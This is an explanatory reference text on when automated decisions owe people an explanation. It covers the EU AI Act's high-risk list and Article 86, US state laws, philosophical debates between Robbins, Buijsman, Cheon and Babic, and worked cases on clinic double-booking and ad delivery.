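The provider itself decides whether an exemption applies. It must record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can overrule it and impose a fine. But in the meantime, whether the people affected can ask for an explanation may depend on a company that has never dealt with them.

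### Similar systems on different sides of the line

*Credit.* A system that scores a person's ability to repay a mortgage is high-risk, whereas one that scores a company from its balance sheet is not. This makes sense in a law meant to protect people, but the boundary is awkward for small businesses. Suppose a baker borrows through her own limited company and the bank's model evaluates her personally as the loan's backer. The draft still leaves the system off the high-risk list because the company is the main beneficiary, even though she could lose her savings if it defaults.

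Coverage also depends on the type of loan. Mortgages and ordinary consumer credit count as essential services, but travel loans and premium credit cards don't. A separate system that only sets the interest rate is outside the list, even if it uses a credit score. Yet paying 7% instead of 4% on a €200,000 interest-only mortgage adds €6,000 a year, which could matter more than being refused a small loan. Fraud detection is also exempt from the credit category, although a false alarm can lead a lender to refuse the loan.

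Under the Act, a tool that helps a criminal court estimate whether a defendant will reoffend is high-risk. The Act bans tools that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will offend. Software that forecasts where burglaries will happen or gives whole neighbourhoods a crime score falls outside the high-risk list because it doesn't assess an identifiable person.

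That exclusion would cover software like the system Lum and Isaac studied in Oakland, where the history of police patrols explained the forecasts better than anything in the algorithm. Residents of a flagged street might face daily patrols even though the Act would not treat the system as high-risk. Here the list is based on what individuals stand to lose and leaves out losses to a group.

*Public benefits.* A system that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk. So is one that flags claims for possible fraud, even if an official investigates every flag, because a flag can delay or suspend payment. The Commission therefore treats fraud flags more seriously in benefit claims than in credit applications. A chatbot that advises an official on the law in a particular claim is also high-risk, but one that only looks up the claimant's age is exempt.

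The draft also exempts tools that translate a claim or summarise its medical reports, as long as the official reviews the relevant information. The exemption relies heavily on that review. An official with twenty files to clear that day may never notice that the summary of a 60-page file leaves out the one page about a claimant's seizures.

The healthcare algorithm that wrongly used cost as a measure of need shows another limit. The benefits category covers only systems that public authorities use, or that others use on their behalf. It would cover a public health service's system for ranking patients for scarce home care, but it might not cover a private hospital's system for ranking its own patients for extra nursing, even if those patients had as much to lose.

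A threshold and a list can disagree about the same decision, as these examples show.

| Decision | On the AI Act's list? | Above the GDPR's threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses a mortgage with no human review | Yes | Yes |
| A loan officer refuses a mortgage after weighing the score with other evidence | Yes | Probably not |
| Software sets a driver's car insurance premium | No, only life and health insurance count | Perhaps, if the price shuts the driver out |
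| Software chooses which streets police patrol | No | No, it makes no decision about an individual |
| A shop's software withholds a $2 discount | No | Almost certainly not |

### Whether firms can apply the list

Early evidence suggests that firms find a list of uses hard to apply, even though it should be more predictable than a threshold. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, assessed 106 systems from a range of business functions. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been between 18% and 58%.

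The study examined a draft of the Act, before legislators had settled the exemptions and three years before the Commission's examples. The sample wasn't random, so the 40% can't be generalized to all European companies. The new guidelines should resolve some of the doubtful cases, but others will remain because someone still has to judge whether a summary "materially influences" a decision or whether a particular loan is essential.

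### The right to explanation in Article 86

Article 86 combines a list with a threshold. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person has a right to an explanation when all of these hold:

- an organisation made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure
- the decision has legal effects on the person or "similarly significantly affects" them
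- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights
- no other EU law already gives them the same right, and no valid exception applies

They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, meaning the organisation that used the system (such as Ruth's bank), rather than on the company that built the model.

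Article 86 gives way to other EU law, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that it matters only to the extent that a person has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. The most important gap in the GDPR's coverage is partly automated decisions. If a loan officer refused Ruth after weighing her score with other evidence, the GDPR might give her no right to an explanation, but under Article 86 the bank would have to tell her how the officer used the score and what else counted.

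A manual on the site of Austria's social ministry notes that people often need such an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Vredenburgh makes the same argument about self-advocacy, but Article 86 protects self-advocacy only for listed uses.

### The present timetable

The main duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

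The date from which people can rely on Article 86 is less clear. The right is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and the amending regulation doesn't mention it. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment leaves unchanged the dates of obligations it doesn't specifically address, which suggests the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 86 may do little in practice before December 2027, because the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The Act will apply to operators of a system already on the market by that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that bought a scoring model in 2025 and never redesigned it might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. For systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

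### Consequential decisions in US states

Several American states also combine a list with a threshold. Colorado passed the best-known of these laws in 2024 and in 2025 postponed its start to June 2026. As first passed, it covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", defined as one with a legal or similarly significant effect on access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services. Criminal sentencing was not on the list. Unlike the EU's credit category, the law also covered decisions affecting the cost or terms of a service, so a system that only set interest rates could count.

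After an adverse decision, the 2024 text required the deployer to give the principal reasons, how the system had contributed, and the type and source of the data. The person could correct false data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible.

California's regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, use a shorter list of "significant decisions" and give people access to information about a system's logic. They apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them by assigning a reviewer who understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Whether California's rules apply therefore depends on human involvement, which is not the case under the AI Act.

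Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, gives people the right to question the result when a company profiles them for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The law defines these decisions by a list that, unlike Colorado's, includes criminal justice. People can learn the reason for the result and, where feasible, what they could have done to get a different one and what they could do in future. The last two amount to a legal right to a counterfactual explanation.

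### Whether any law reaches beyond the model

None of these laws expressly requires a structural explanation for the decision-subject, though some require more than an account of the model. Under Article 86, the bank would have to tell Ruth what part the score played in its procedure. Colorado's 2024 text required disclosure of the data's source, and since 2023 Canada's directive has required departments to explain where training data came from and how it was collected. Ruth could learn from such an explanation that the information came from a credit bureau and where to dispute it, but not why the bureau had recorded only two of her twenty years of regular payments.

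Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using postal codes as a proxy for protected groups when AI helps them make employment decisions. The rule makes sense only because of the history of residential segregation. Legislators already took that history into account, so employers don't have to explain it to applicants.

The AI Act's data-governance duties come closest to requiring an account of social conditions. Under Article 10, the provider of a high-risk system must examine its data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. It must also address its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. This second duty is well suited to models with a bad proxy. The provider of a reoffending tool would have to consider whether re-arrest adequately represents reoffending, and the provider of the care management algorithm would have to consider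 whether cost represents need.

A provider could satisfy the duty without giving a full structural explanation. For example, it could record that arrests undercount some offences but not investigate where police patrol. The defendant wouldn't receive this record, because it is part of the documentation the provider keeps for authorities. Providers of software that forecasts burglaries by street don't have this duty, because the list doesn't cover their systems.

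To find biases of this kind, a company often has to compare results by race, health or another sensitive characteristic, but data protection law restricts the use of such data. Providers of high-risk AI systems already had limited permission to process it. The 2026 amendment extends that permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. This makes studies like the one that exposed bias in the care management algorithm easier to do, but doesn't require them.

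The other candidate is the *fundamental rights impact assessment*, which some deployers must complete before first using a high-risk system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page, the duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance. A private employer that uses a hiring model isn't covered unless it provides public services.

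The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The third and fourth items require the bank to look beyond the model, since it can't work out whom its system is likely to harm from the weights alone. Ruth's bank might write that people with thin credit files face unreliable scores and unfair refusals. That finding would be useful, and the bank might respond by accepting rent receipts. But it could complete all six items without asking why some groups have thinner files. The bank then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but Article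 27 doesn't require it to send them to Ruth.

In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) examine whether the model adequately protects people, especially those who are vulnerable or face several kinds of disadvantage at once. They argue that AI can affect more than the 23 rights the Act identifies. A longer list of rights would make assessments more complete, but it wouldn't by itself show a deployer what caused a harm.

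A methods note from inside the Commission attracted attention in November 2026, but its purpose is narrower than that might suggest. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the note dates from May and advises researchers who apply for EU funding. It explicitly isn't official EU guidance, and it doesn't mention this year's changes to the Act.

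Under this method, an assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm, how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to put right. The assessor doesn't convert the ratings into numbers or average them across rights. If a credit model poses a low risk to privacy and a very high risk to equal treatment, the assessor keeps both ratings. This avoids the problem with adding up points in Canada's questionnaire.

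The note also warns against relying on the data protection assessments that companies already carry out, arguing that in practice these give limited attention to other rights and justify decisions in terms of data protection. A bank might show that it stored Ruth's file securely and used it lawfully while paying little attention to whether the score treated her fairly. Rating equal treatment separately makes fairness harder to neglect, but the criteria measure only the size of a harm and don't cover its origin.

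National bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, can request the documents that companies keep under the AI Act when they need them for their work. Since the 2026 amendment, these requests go through the market surveillance authority. An equality body could then compare a provider's assumption that re-arrest represents reoffending with its own evidence about where police patrol. It would have to write the structural explanation itself, because the Act doesn't require the provider to write one.

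## The costs of requiring explanation in low-stakes uses

A legislator who thinks these laws require too little explanation could require a structural explanation for every automated decision. A music service would have to study the history of the record industry before recommending a song, and few listeners would benefit.

A law that requires explanations where nothing at stake warrants them is an example of overextension. It can demand an explanation that nobody has a claim to, or a structural explanation, which goes beyond the model, where a model-level one would do. Offering an explanation to someone who needs something else, such as a medical test, is a separate mistake, and it can happen however high the stakes are.

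### What the errors cost

Requiring an unnecessary explanation can make a model less accurate. Robbins sees no good reason to make banks explain fraud alerts on card payments, since customers can clear the alerts themselves. Suppose a bank's opaque model catches 90% of fraudulent payments, and a simpler model that staff can explain catches 85%. With the simpler model, the bank could give customers reasons for a lock, which they can remove in a minute. But in a month with 10,000 fraudulent payments averaging $200, that model would miss another 500, worth $100,000.

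Requiring explanation does not always reduce accuracy. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and simple models have predicted reoffending as well as complicated ones. A company that claims it would lose accuracy should therefore have to show this for the use in question.

Explanations also take time. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) gives emergency response as a case where speed can matter more than explanation. Software that recognises cardiac arrests would lose its whole head start if its explanation took 30 seconds to read.

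Another drawback is that explanations can disclose how decisions are made. Martens and colleagues point out that telling an applicant "you would have got the loan with an income above $3,000" reveals the bank's threshold. That may be acceptable in lending, where the applicant gets useful advice, but in fraud detection, thieves would learn what to avoid from the same kind of explanation.

When a model-level explanation would be enough, requiring a structural one mainly wastes expert time. The applicant whose income a clerk mistyped needed only an attribution, while a study of why some groups have thin credit files required the credit reports of 50 million people. Suppose a regulator's analysts can complete 40 such studies a year and the law demands one for each of 400 systems. The last system would wait ten years, unless the analysts rushed the studies. If only 20 of the systems seriously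 affected people's health, liberty or income, the analysts could study just those properly in six months.

An explanation can falsely reassure people who need something else. Martens and colleagues warn that a doctor may follow bad advice because the explanation agrees with what the doctor already believes, even though the model doesn't work that way. A company can also choose which true explanation to give. In one of their examples, a bank tells an applicant that a higher income, a longer time in the job and a smaller loan would have changed the result, but leaves out that being male would have changed it too.

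Robbins (2025) argues in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* that an explanation is ethically unnecessary when someone can check the output independently. If software classifies a mole as cancerous, learning that it reacted to the mole's edge would add little to a biopsy. If it classifies the mole as benign, a follow-up appointment would still protect the patient better than knowing which pixels led to that result.

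### Robbins's catch

Robbins's 2019 paper also argues that requiring explanations from machine learning defeats itself, even for decisions that do need explaining. The argument takes its name from Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, in which an airman can stop flying missions only if he is insane, but asking to stop proves that he is sane. Applied to a loan, it runs as follows:

1. The bank needs an explanation so that a person can check whether the model relied on acceptable considerations.
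2. That person must already know which considerations are acceptable. They would reject an explanation that cited the applicant's height and the skin colour of the neighbours, and accept one that cited debts and savings.
3. Anyone who knows the acceptable considerations can write them into an ordinary program with fixed rules.
4. People can read the rules of such a program, so it needs no special method to explain it.
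5. The bank therefore has no need for machine learning.

An explanation can't justify a decision if nobody knows which considerations are acceptable. If a diagnostic model relied on a very specific eye colour, a doctor couldn't tell whether that was a good reason or a fluke. Robbins accepts that the explanation could have scientific value, because researchers might investigate and find a real link. But once they had confirmed it, programmers could add eye colour to the fixed rules.

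The third step is the weakest. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that people can often judge a decision without being able to write down the rules for making it. We can tell whether someone has identified a cat on the right basis, and whether a driver braked for a good reason, but nobody has written a complete set of rules for either skill. Developers turned to machine learning because such rules are hard to write.

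Robbins might answer that lending is different because the list of relevant considerations is short. Even then, the list may not be enough. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a law school that has agreed to consider only applicants' college grades and their scores on the admission test, the LSAT. It still has to decide how much each should count. Suppose one applicant has a grade average of 3.9 and a test score of 160, and another has 3.5 and 170. Two possible formulas give opposite rankings:

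10 × grades + test: 199 for the first applicant, 205 for the second

30 × grades + test: 277 for the first applicant, 275 for the second

Machine learning could find the weights that best predict success at law school. The school could then publish the formula, so Robbins could argue that the result is an ordinary program. This argument works for two inputs, and where it works, it is a good reason to use the readable formula. It is much harder to make when hundreds of inputs interact.

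A reviewer doesn't need a complete list of good reasons to spot a bad one. A bank can forbid the use of height without having settled everything that makes a borrower reliable. Robbins's 2025 paper gives a partial answer to this, which is that models find patterns people can't put into words, and some combination of harmless-looking inputs may stand in for race without any reviewer noticing. This is a good reason to compare results across groups as well as reading explanations, but catching the bad reasons that people can recognise is still useful.

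The second step can also be difficult because people may need to know about social conditions before they can do the checking that Robbins describes. Most reviewers, for example, would have accepted past medical costs as a sign of need unless they knew about the racial gap in spending.

### Explicability as a duty with exceptions

Robbins was criticizing a proposal by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues to add "explicability" to the four established principles of medical ethics, which are to do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and act justly. Cheon defends explicability as a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. For example, an accurate but opaque diagnostic system might be justified if a clearer one would miss more disease.

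Cheon applies the duty to explain only to morally significant uses, mainly those that assess someone's abilities or character in ways that affect their life. The duty doesn't cover spam filters or programs that play the board game Go. A supporter of the principle can therefore oppose requiring explanations for low-stakes uses as firmly as Robbins does.

Cheon also objects that Robbins considers only what explanations do for the person using a system. The people the system assesses also need grounds for trusting it. They may not be able to judge every reason they receive, but without any reasons they have even less basis for trusting it. The applicant with the mistyped income, for example, could spot the error without having a view on how banks should weigh income.

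In a later paper, Robbins goes further and denies that explanations produced after the fact have any ethical value. In hiring, nobody can verify that a model chose the best candidate, so people have to evaluate the considerations behind the choice. Robbins argues that using a method such as SHAP for this is like asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members.

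The comparison leaves out that SHAP can run the model thousands of times with different inputs, which outsiders can't do with a hiring committee. If they could make the committee repeat its decision with one detail of an application changed, they would learn a good deal about what had mattered. They still might not learn why it should matter, which supports Robbins's narrower point that an attribution can't replace a justification.

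### The case for accuracy alone

Some philosophers deny that opaque systems need explanations even when lives depend on them. Buijsman's 2023 chapter examines three versions of this view.

In 2019, Alex London compared opaque models with medical treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still can't fully explain lithium's effect on mood. They have also sometimes used harmful treatments because the theories behind them were convincing. London concluded that hospitals should choose systems by their tested accuracy, because a less accurate system leaves more disease undiagnosed. Buijsman replied that treatments differ from decisions, since a doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why they prescribed it to a particular patient.

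Durán and Jongsma (2021) draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. They also see a regress, since a tool that explains an opaque model would itself need explaining. Buijsman answers that some tools avoid this problem. For instance, anyone can check a counterfactual by changing the input and running the model again.

Their idea of reliability requires expert knowledge that an output is a sound basis for the decision, as well as good test scores. A system that rated people's criminality from photographs would fail this requirement even if it did well in tests, because experts have no reason to think that faces reveal criminality. Reliabilists therefore also have to look beyond the model.

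Krishnan (2020) argues that other methods can serve each purpose of explanation. To find discrimination, an auditor can compare outcomes between groups, as the hospital study did, and inspect the training data. When a doctor and a model disagree, Krishnan suggests finding out which features each relied on. Buijsman doubts that this is enough. If both relied on the same shadow on a scan and reached opposite conclusions, a list of features wouldn't show which interpretation was better.

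All three arguments are mainly about explaining the model. They do less to remove the need for structural explanation, because accuracy only measures how well a model predicts its chosen target. The hospital's algorithm predicted costs accurately, but this did not help the patients whose needs it underestimated.

### Accurate systems and inaccurate decisions

In the 2026 paper, Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but argues that a system's accuracy doesn't determine them. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and may ignore the system's good advice or follow its bad advice.

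One experiment asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They answered, saw the answer of a system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their own. They were right 55.5% of the time unaided and 53.9% with the system's help. When their answer differed from the system's, they kept their own 72% of the time.

These figures are puzzling. If participants switched in 28% of disagreements regardless of who was right, and their errors were independent of the system's, their accuracy should have risen to about 64%. A result near 54% would make sense if the advice they saw was right only half the time, which could have happened if the researchers deliberately showed a mixture of good and bad advice. The experiment is good evidence that people often stick to their own judgement, but weaker evidence that advice with 86% accuracy would leave them no better off.

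In one study, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they relied on it too much. They spent less time on the candidates and clicked on fewer details.

Business consultants showed a similar pattern in an experiment with 758 participants and GPT-4, a 2023 language model. The model improved their performance on product ideas by 40%, but their answers to business problems were 23% worse than those of unaided colleagues. A short training session made those answers even worse. Current models are far more capable, so the size of these effects has probably changed, but people can over-rely on better models too.

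It is less clear that explanations solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that attributions and counterfactuals have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments. He notes that they also did little to help people predict what the system would do, and infers that they failed to explain the system. That inference could be used to excuse any disappointing result, but other studies give it some support. People relied less on wrong answers and performed better when researchers designed explanations that made the system's answers easier to check.

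Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system improves decisions in practice, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it. Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy would still apply, though Cordasco and Véliz doubt that it can support a general right to explanation.

### Opaque systems in supporting roles

Buijsman proposes using opaque systems in ways that let people explain the final decision without referring to them. One system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has it. The doctor can then explain the diagnosis by citing the test results. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system examined scans independently, and the hospital called the patient back if either found something suspicious.

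One health insurer's system automatically paid claims that scored above a threshold and sent the rest to employees, who assessed them without AI assistance. Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims and pays 7,000 automatically, and employees approve 2,000 of the rest. Only 1,000 claims are refused, and an employee can give reasons for each refusal. The insurer spends its effort explaining the decisions people are most likely to contest.

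This approach is an attractive way to limit the work of explanation, but it may hide a smaller harm. The 2,000 people whose claims employees approved had to wait longer for their money. If most of them came from one district, they could reasonably ask why the system had flagged their claims, and the employees' reasons for approving the claims wouldn't answer that question.

### Justification instead of explanation

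Babic and colleagues would change what people ask for. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. If John gives blood to get a free test for an infection, the test is his motivating reason, but it doesn't justify putting other patients at risk when he could have seen his doctor.

Some argue that methods such as SHAP and LIME are presented as giving motivating reasons but can't provide them. They think a person affected by a decision should instead get a justification, meaning an acceptable ethical case for how the system distributes benefits and harms.

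In one example, an opaque model predicts when patients will die. Researchers at Stanford developed a similar model to identify people who might benefit from palliative care. Before telling a patient the prediction, a doctor has to consider whether the patient would want to know and how the news might affect the rest of their life. Even a perfect explanation of how the model reached its prediction would not answer either question.

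In the second case, a model decides who receives scarce donor organs. Tom, who needs a kidney, is low on the list and asks why. An attribution might show that his age counted against him, but he also wants to know whether age should count. A justification could cite how urgently each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many years of life it would add. It could also rule out race and religion as factors, whatever the consequences.

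Babic and colleagues argue that understanding a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. Scientists don't fully understand how paracetamol works, but people trust it because trials and regulators have shown that it is safe and effective. Patients who perfectly understood an otherwise fair organ-allocation system would trust it less if it gave drivers of red sports cars a lower chance of receiving an organ.

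Justification has been compared with a legal appeal. An appeal court normally examines the reasons the trial judge gave and doesn't try to discover hidden motives. But the trial judge has at least written those reasons for the case in question. If a hospital writes a justification after its model has ranked the patients, it needs some evidence that the ranking follows the principles it cites. Suppose a patient called Tom is low on the list because someone recorded his blood type wrongly. His place would be a mistake even if the hospital's policy were entirely justified. Tom needs to know which facts the system used as well as why those facts should matter.

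### Whether justification brings social facts back

Justifying an allocation can require the same facts as a structural explanation. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and discovers that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. Whether the sickest-first rule still justifies this result depends on what caused the disparity.

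Suppose the hospital refuses 80 of 100 Black patients and 20 of 100 white patients. If 20 of the Black patients and 80 of the white patients were seriously ill, the hospital may have followed its rule. If 80 in each group were seriously ill, it broke the rule by refusing 60 seriously ill Black patients. The model's scores could be identical in both cases, so no attribution would distinguish them.

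The missing fact doesn't have to be social, as with the clinic's faulty blood-pressure monitors. But if the hospital missed the 60 patients because they had seen doctors less often and had fewer diagnoses on record, it would have to look at access to care. Organ allocation could raise a similar question. A patient who lives near the hospital and has help at home may recover better, so a rule that favours likely success may also favour people with money and family support. The hospital couldn't properly defend the rule without considering this.

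Babic and colleagues recognise that their proposal resembles Smart and Kasirzadeh's, but the two differ in their moral theory. Smart and Kasirzadeh draw on Young, who wanted to assign responsibility for structural injustice without blame. Babic and colleagues give more weight to consequences and are willing to blame the people responsible for an unjustified decision.

They leave open exactly when someone has a duty to justify a decision. They see little sense in justifying every trade by a high-speed financial algorithm, but think a patient refused scarce medical care may have a right to a justification. For decisions in between, they suggest giving one only to people who ask. If a shop's model made a million decisions and one person in a thousand asked about theirs, the shop would have to justify 1,000 decisions instead of a million. But the people with the best grounds for complaint may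 not ask, because they may not know they have any.

### What people want and what they are owed

Public demand is useful when designing a service, for instance in deciding whether to display an explanation or put it behind a button. It might also seem a simpler guide to where explanations are worth providing, since a music service need not explain why a song came next if nobody wants to know. Demand has some moral weight too. Cheon argues that a trade-off between explicability and other values is legitimate only if the people it affects accept it, and Krishnan allows that the public may refuse opaque systems in some settings even if they are reliable.

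But what people want can depend on what they already know. Ruth, for instance, may not ask for more than her reason codes if she blames herself for the refusal. Satisfaction is also a poor guide, since the explanations in the Dublin court experiment raised trust without showing that the ruling was sound. Cheon separates trust from trustworthiness for this reason. A company may profit from its customers' trust, but it has a duty to be trustworthy. Babic and colleagues warn that justifications can be used to placate people and suppress criticism.

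A majority's preference also can't cancel a minority's claim. Suppose 95 of 100 patients would choose an opaque scanner because it detects more cancers than one that doctors can explain. If the scanner works badly on dark skin and the other five patients have dark skin, the 95 can accept that trade-off for themselves but not on behalf of the five.

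## A procedure for deciding, tried on hard cases

A hospital choosing between those two scanners has to consider stakes, power, social causes and cost together. The six steps below arrange the tests for these factors in sequence. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists proposed the individual tests, but the combination is new to this reference, and nobody has tried it in practice.

1. Name the decision, the question and who is asking it. "Is the bank's model explainable?" is too vague to answer. "Why did the bank refuse Ruth instead of lending to her?" is specific enough.
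2. Estimate the stakes of one decision, and then of all the decisions that share its cause. If both are trivial, stop, because nobody has a claim to an explanation.
3. Ask whether the people affected can go elsewhere, whether the institution has authority over them, and what they or someone acting for them could do with an explanation. High stakes usually create a claim by themselves, but when the stakes are moderate, the claim depends on these answers.
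4. Write down the best model-level answer and check whether it settles the question. If it doesn't, look for the missing cause, which may be a choice the developers made or a social condition that shaped the data, the target or the use.
5. Choose who should receive the explanation.
6. Compare its cost with what the recipient could do with it, and check whether something cheaper, such as a medical test, would serve them better.

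For the fifth step, *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes developers, who want to fix a model; operators, such as doctors, who act on its output; validators, such as auditors, who check it; and subjects, who are affected by the result. Each group may need a different explanation of the same case. A company that gives different explanations risks telling its customers one thing and its regulator another. *Explanation for Whom?* suggests keeping a single record of each decision, with separate answers to different people's questions, so that any differences between the answers are visible.

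The procedure has four possible outputs.

| Output | Evidence it needs | Who could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | A check that errors are minor, easy to reverse and not concentrated in one group | The organisation that uses the system |
| Model-level explanation | The model, the person's data, and a test that the explanation matches how the model behaves | The developer or the organisation that uses the system |
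| Account of design choices, such as the target | Records of what the developers chose and rejected, and tests of the alternatives | The developer, with whoever set the system's goal |
| Full structural analysis | Data from outside the model, such as surveys or linked records, that could prove the proposed cause wrong | Social scientists working with auditors, regulators or the organisation |

Few companies could produce the last of these on their own. Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that many machine learning practitioners lack the training, time or incentives to analyse social structures.

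### Pet photos and songs

Suppose a phone app sorts its owner's photos into cats and dogs, and the owner asks why it filed a terrier under cats. The mistake wastes a few seconds, and a thousand of them would waste an hour or two over several years. The owner can switch to another app, and a map of the pixels that influenced the label would fully answer the question. The procedure therefore doesn't require the app to give users an explanation, though a developer may still want the pixel map for debugging.

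Now suppose a landlord who bans dogs runs the same classifier on footage from the hallway and fines a tenant $200. The tenant can't easily move out, the landlord enforces the rule, and the tenant could use an explanation to contest the fine. The landlord should show the tenant the image and the pixels that led to the result, which takes almost no effort. These may show that the classifier mistook a neighbour's large cat for a dog. Answering the tenant's question doesn't require social history, so a model-level explanation is enough.

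A music recommender is a harder case because social conditions probably do affect its output. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran Facebook ads for lists of the year's best albums, aimed at the same audience. By their estimate, the people who saw the country music ad were 80% white, compared with 13% for hip-hop and 45% for a general list. They note that if tastes differ between groups, one could argue that the platform's measure of relevance was working as intended.

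A full answer to why a service never suggests country music to a listener might therefore require a social explanation. But the listener loses little even over many years and can leave the service at any time, so the procedure stops before the need for a social explanation becomes relevant.

A musician who loses $500 a month after the service changes its ranking has more at stake, and can't easily leave if most of the audience is there. An attribution might show that too few listeners finish the musician's songs. The musician also needs an account of design choices, explaining that the service now ranks songs by how many people finish them, and why. A structural analysis would be worth considering only if the change had cut the income of a whole group of musicians, such as those who sing in a minority language.

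### Double-booked appointments

Missed appointments leave doctors idle, so some clinics give two patients the same slot and hope that one won't come. A model predicts each patient's chance of missing the appointment, and the scheduling software uses these predictions to decide whom to double-book. The chance that both patients arrive is

P(both arrive) = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their chances of staying away. For two patients who each have a 10% chance of staying away, this is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. For two patients with a 40% chance each, it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. A clinic that wants short queues will double-book the second pair.

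This disadvantages anyone in that pair who does turn up, because there is a 60% chance that the other patient has come too. If appointments last 30 minutes and the doctor sees the two in random order, a patient who turns up will wait an extra 0.6 × ½ × 30 = 9 minutes on average because of a prediction that they wouldn't come.

In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. According to Healthcare Brew (2023), about 30% of its patients were Black and 60% white. The best existing scheduling methods minimise a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's overtime and idle time. On the clinic's data, these methods made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients.

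If other patients waited 20 minutes on average, Black patients would wait 26. The same software causes this delay at every visit, so it makes sense to add the delays up, even though six minutes alone seem too trivial to need explaining. A patient with weekly appointments would lose about five hours a year, and 10,000 visits by Black patients would add up to 1,000 hours. Patients may also find it hard to switch specialists, since another may have a long waiting list or not accept their insurance. The stakes are still moderate, but together with the difficulty of switching and the unequal burden, they support a claim to some explanation.

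A patient who asks why they waited so long can be told that the clinic double-booked the slot because of their missed appointments, which is a complete model-level answer. If the clinic's managers ask why Black patients wait longer than others, the model-level answer is that Black patients have missed more appointments, but this doesn't explain why they missed more. In Healthcare IT News' *Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*, Harris blames socioeconomic problems outside patients' control, such as transport.

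One might object that the clinic could fix the waiting times without knowing any of this. Samorani and colleagues designed a schedule that minimises the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest. It removed the gap between racial groups at a similar overall cost, whereas methods that ignored race did not do both. To adopt the new schedule, the managers need only understand the old one's objective, which is a design choice.

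But a fairer schedule doesn't help patients who still miss their treatment. The remedy depends on why they miss it. Text messages may help people who forget, but people without a car need transport, and people who work shifts need evening appointments. Managers who don't know the reason may also decide that the patients are careless and deserve to wait. The managers therefore need a structural analysis, though it can be small.

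Harris's explanation is plausible, but the difference in waiting times doesn't prove it. The clinic could ask a few hundred patients why they missed an appointment, and compare Black and white patients who live equally far away and have no car. It could also offer free transport to a random half of the patients at risk. If the offer didn't reduce missed appointments, transport would be the wrong explanation, or at least a minor one. All this would cost far less than the national study of thin credit files.

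Patients need only a sentence about double-booking and a way to correct the prediction, such as confirming that they have arranged a lift.

### Who sees a house for sale

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but the platform decides which members of that audience see the ad. It holds an auction whenever there is space on someone's screen. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule for scoring each ad:

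total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's estimate of the chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose the bid for a housing ad is 1 and its quality score is 0.01. If the platform estimates a 2% chance of a click for one user and 1% for another, the ad is worth 0.03 for the first user and 0.02 for the second. If the rival ad is worth 0.025 for both, the platform shows the housing ad only to the first user.

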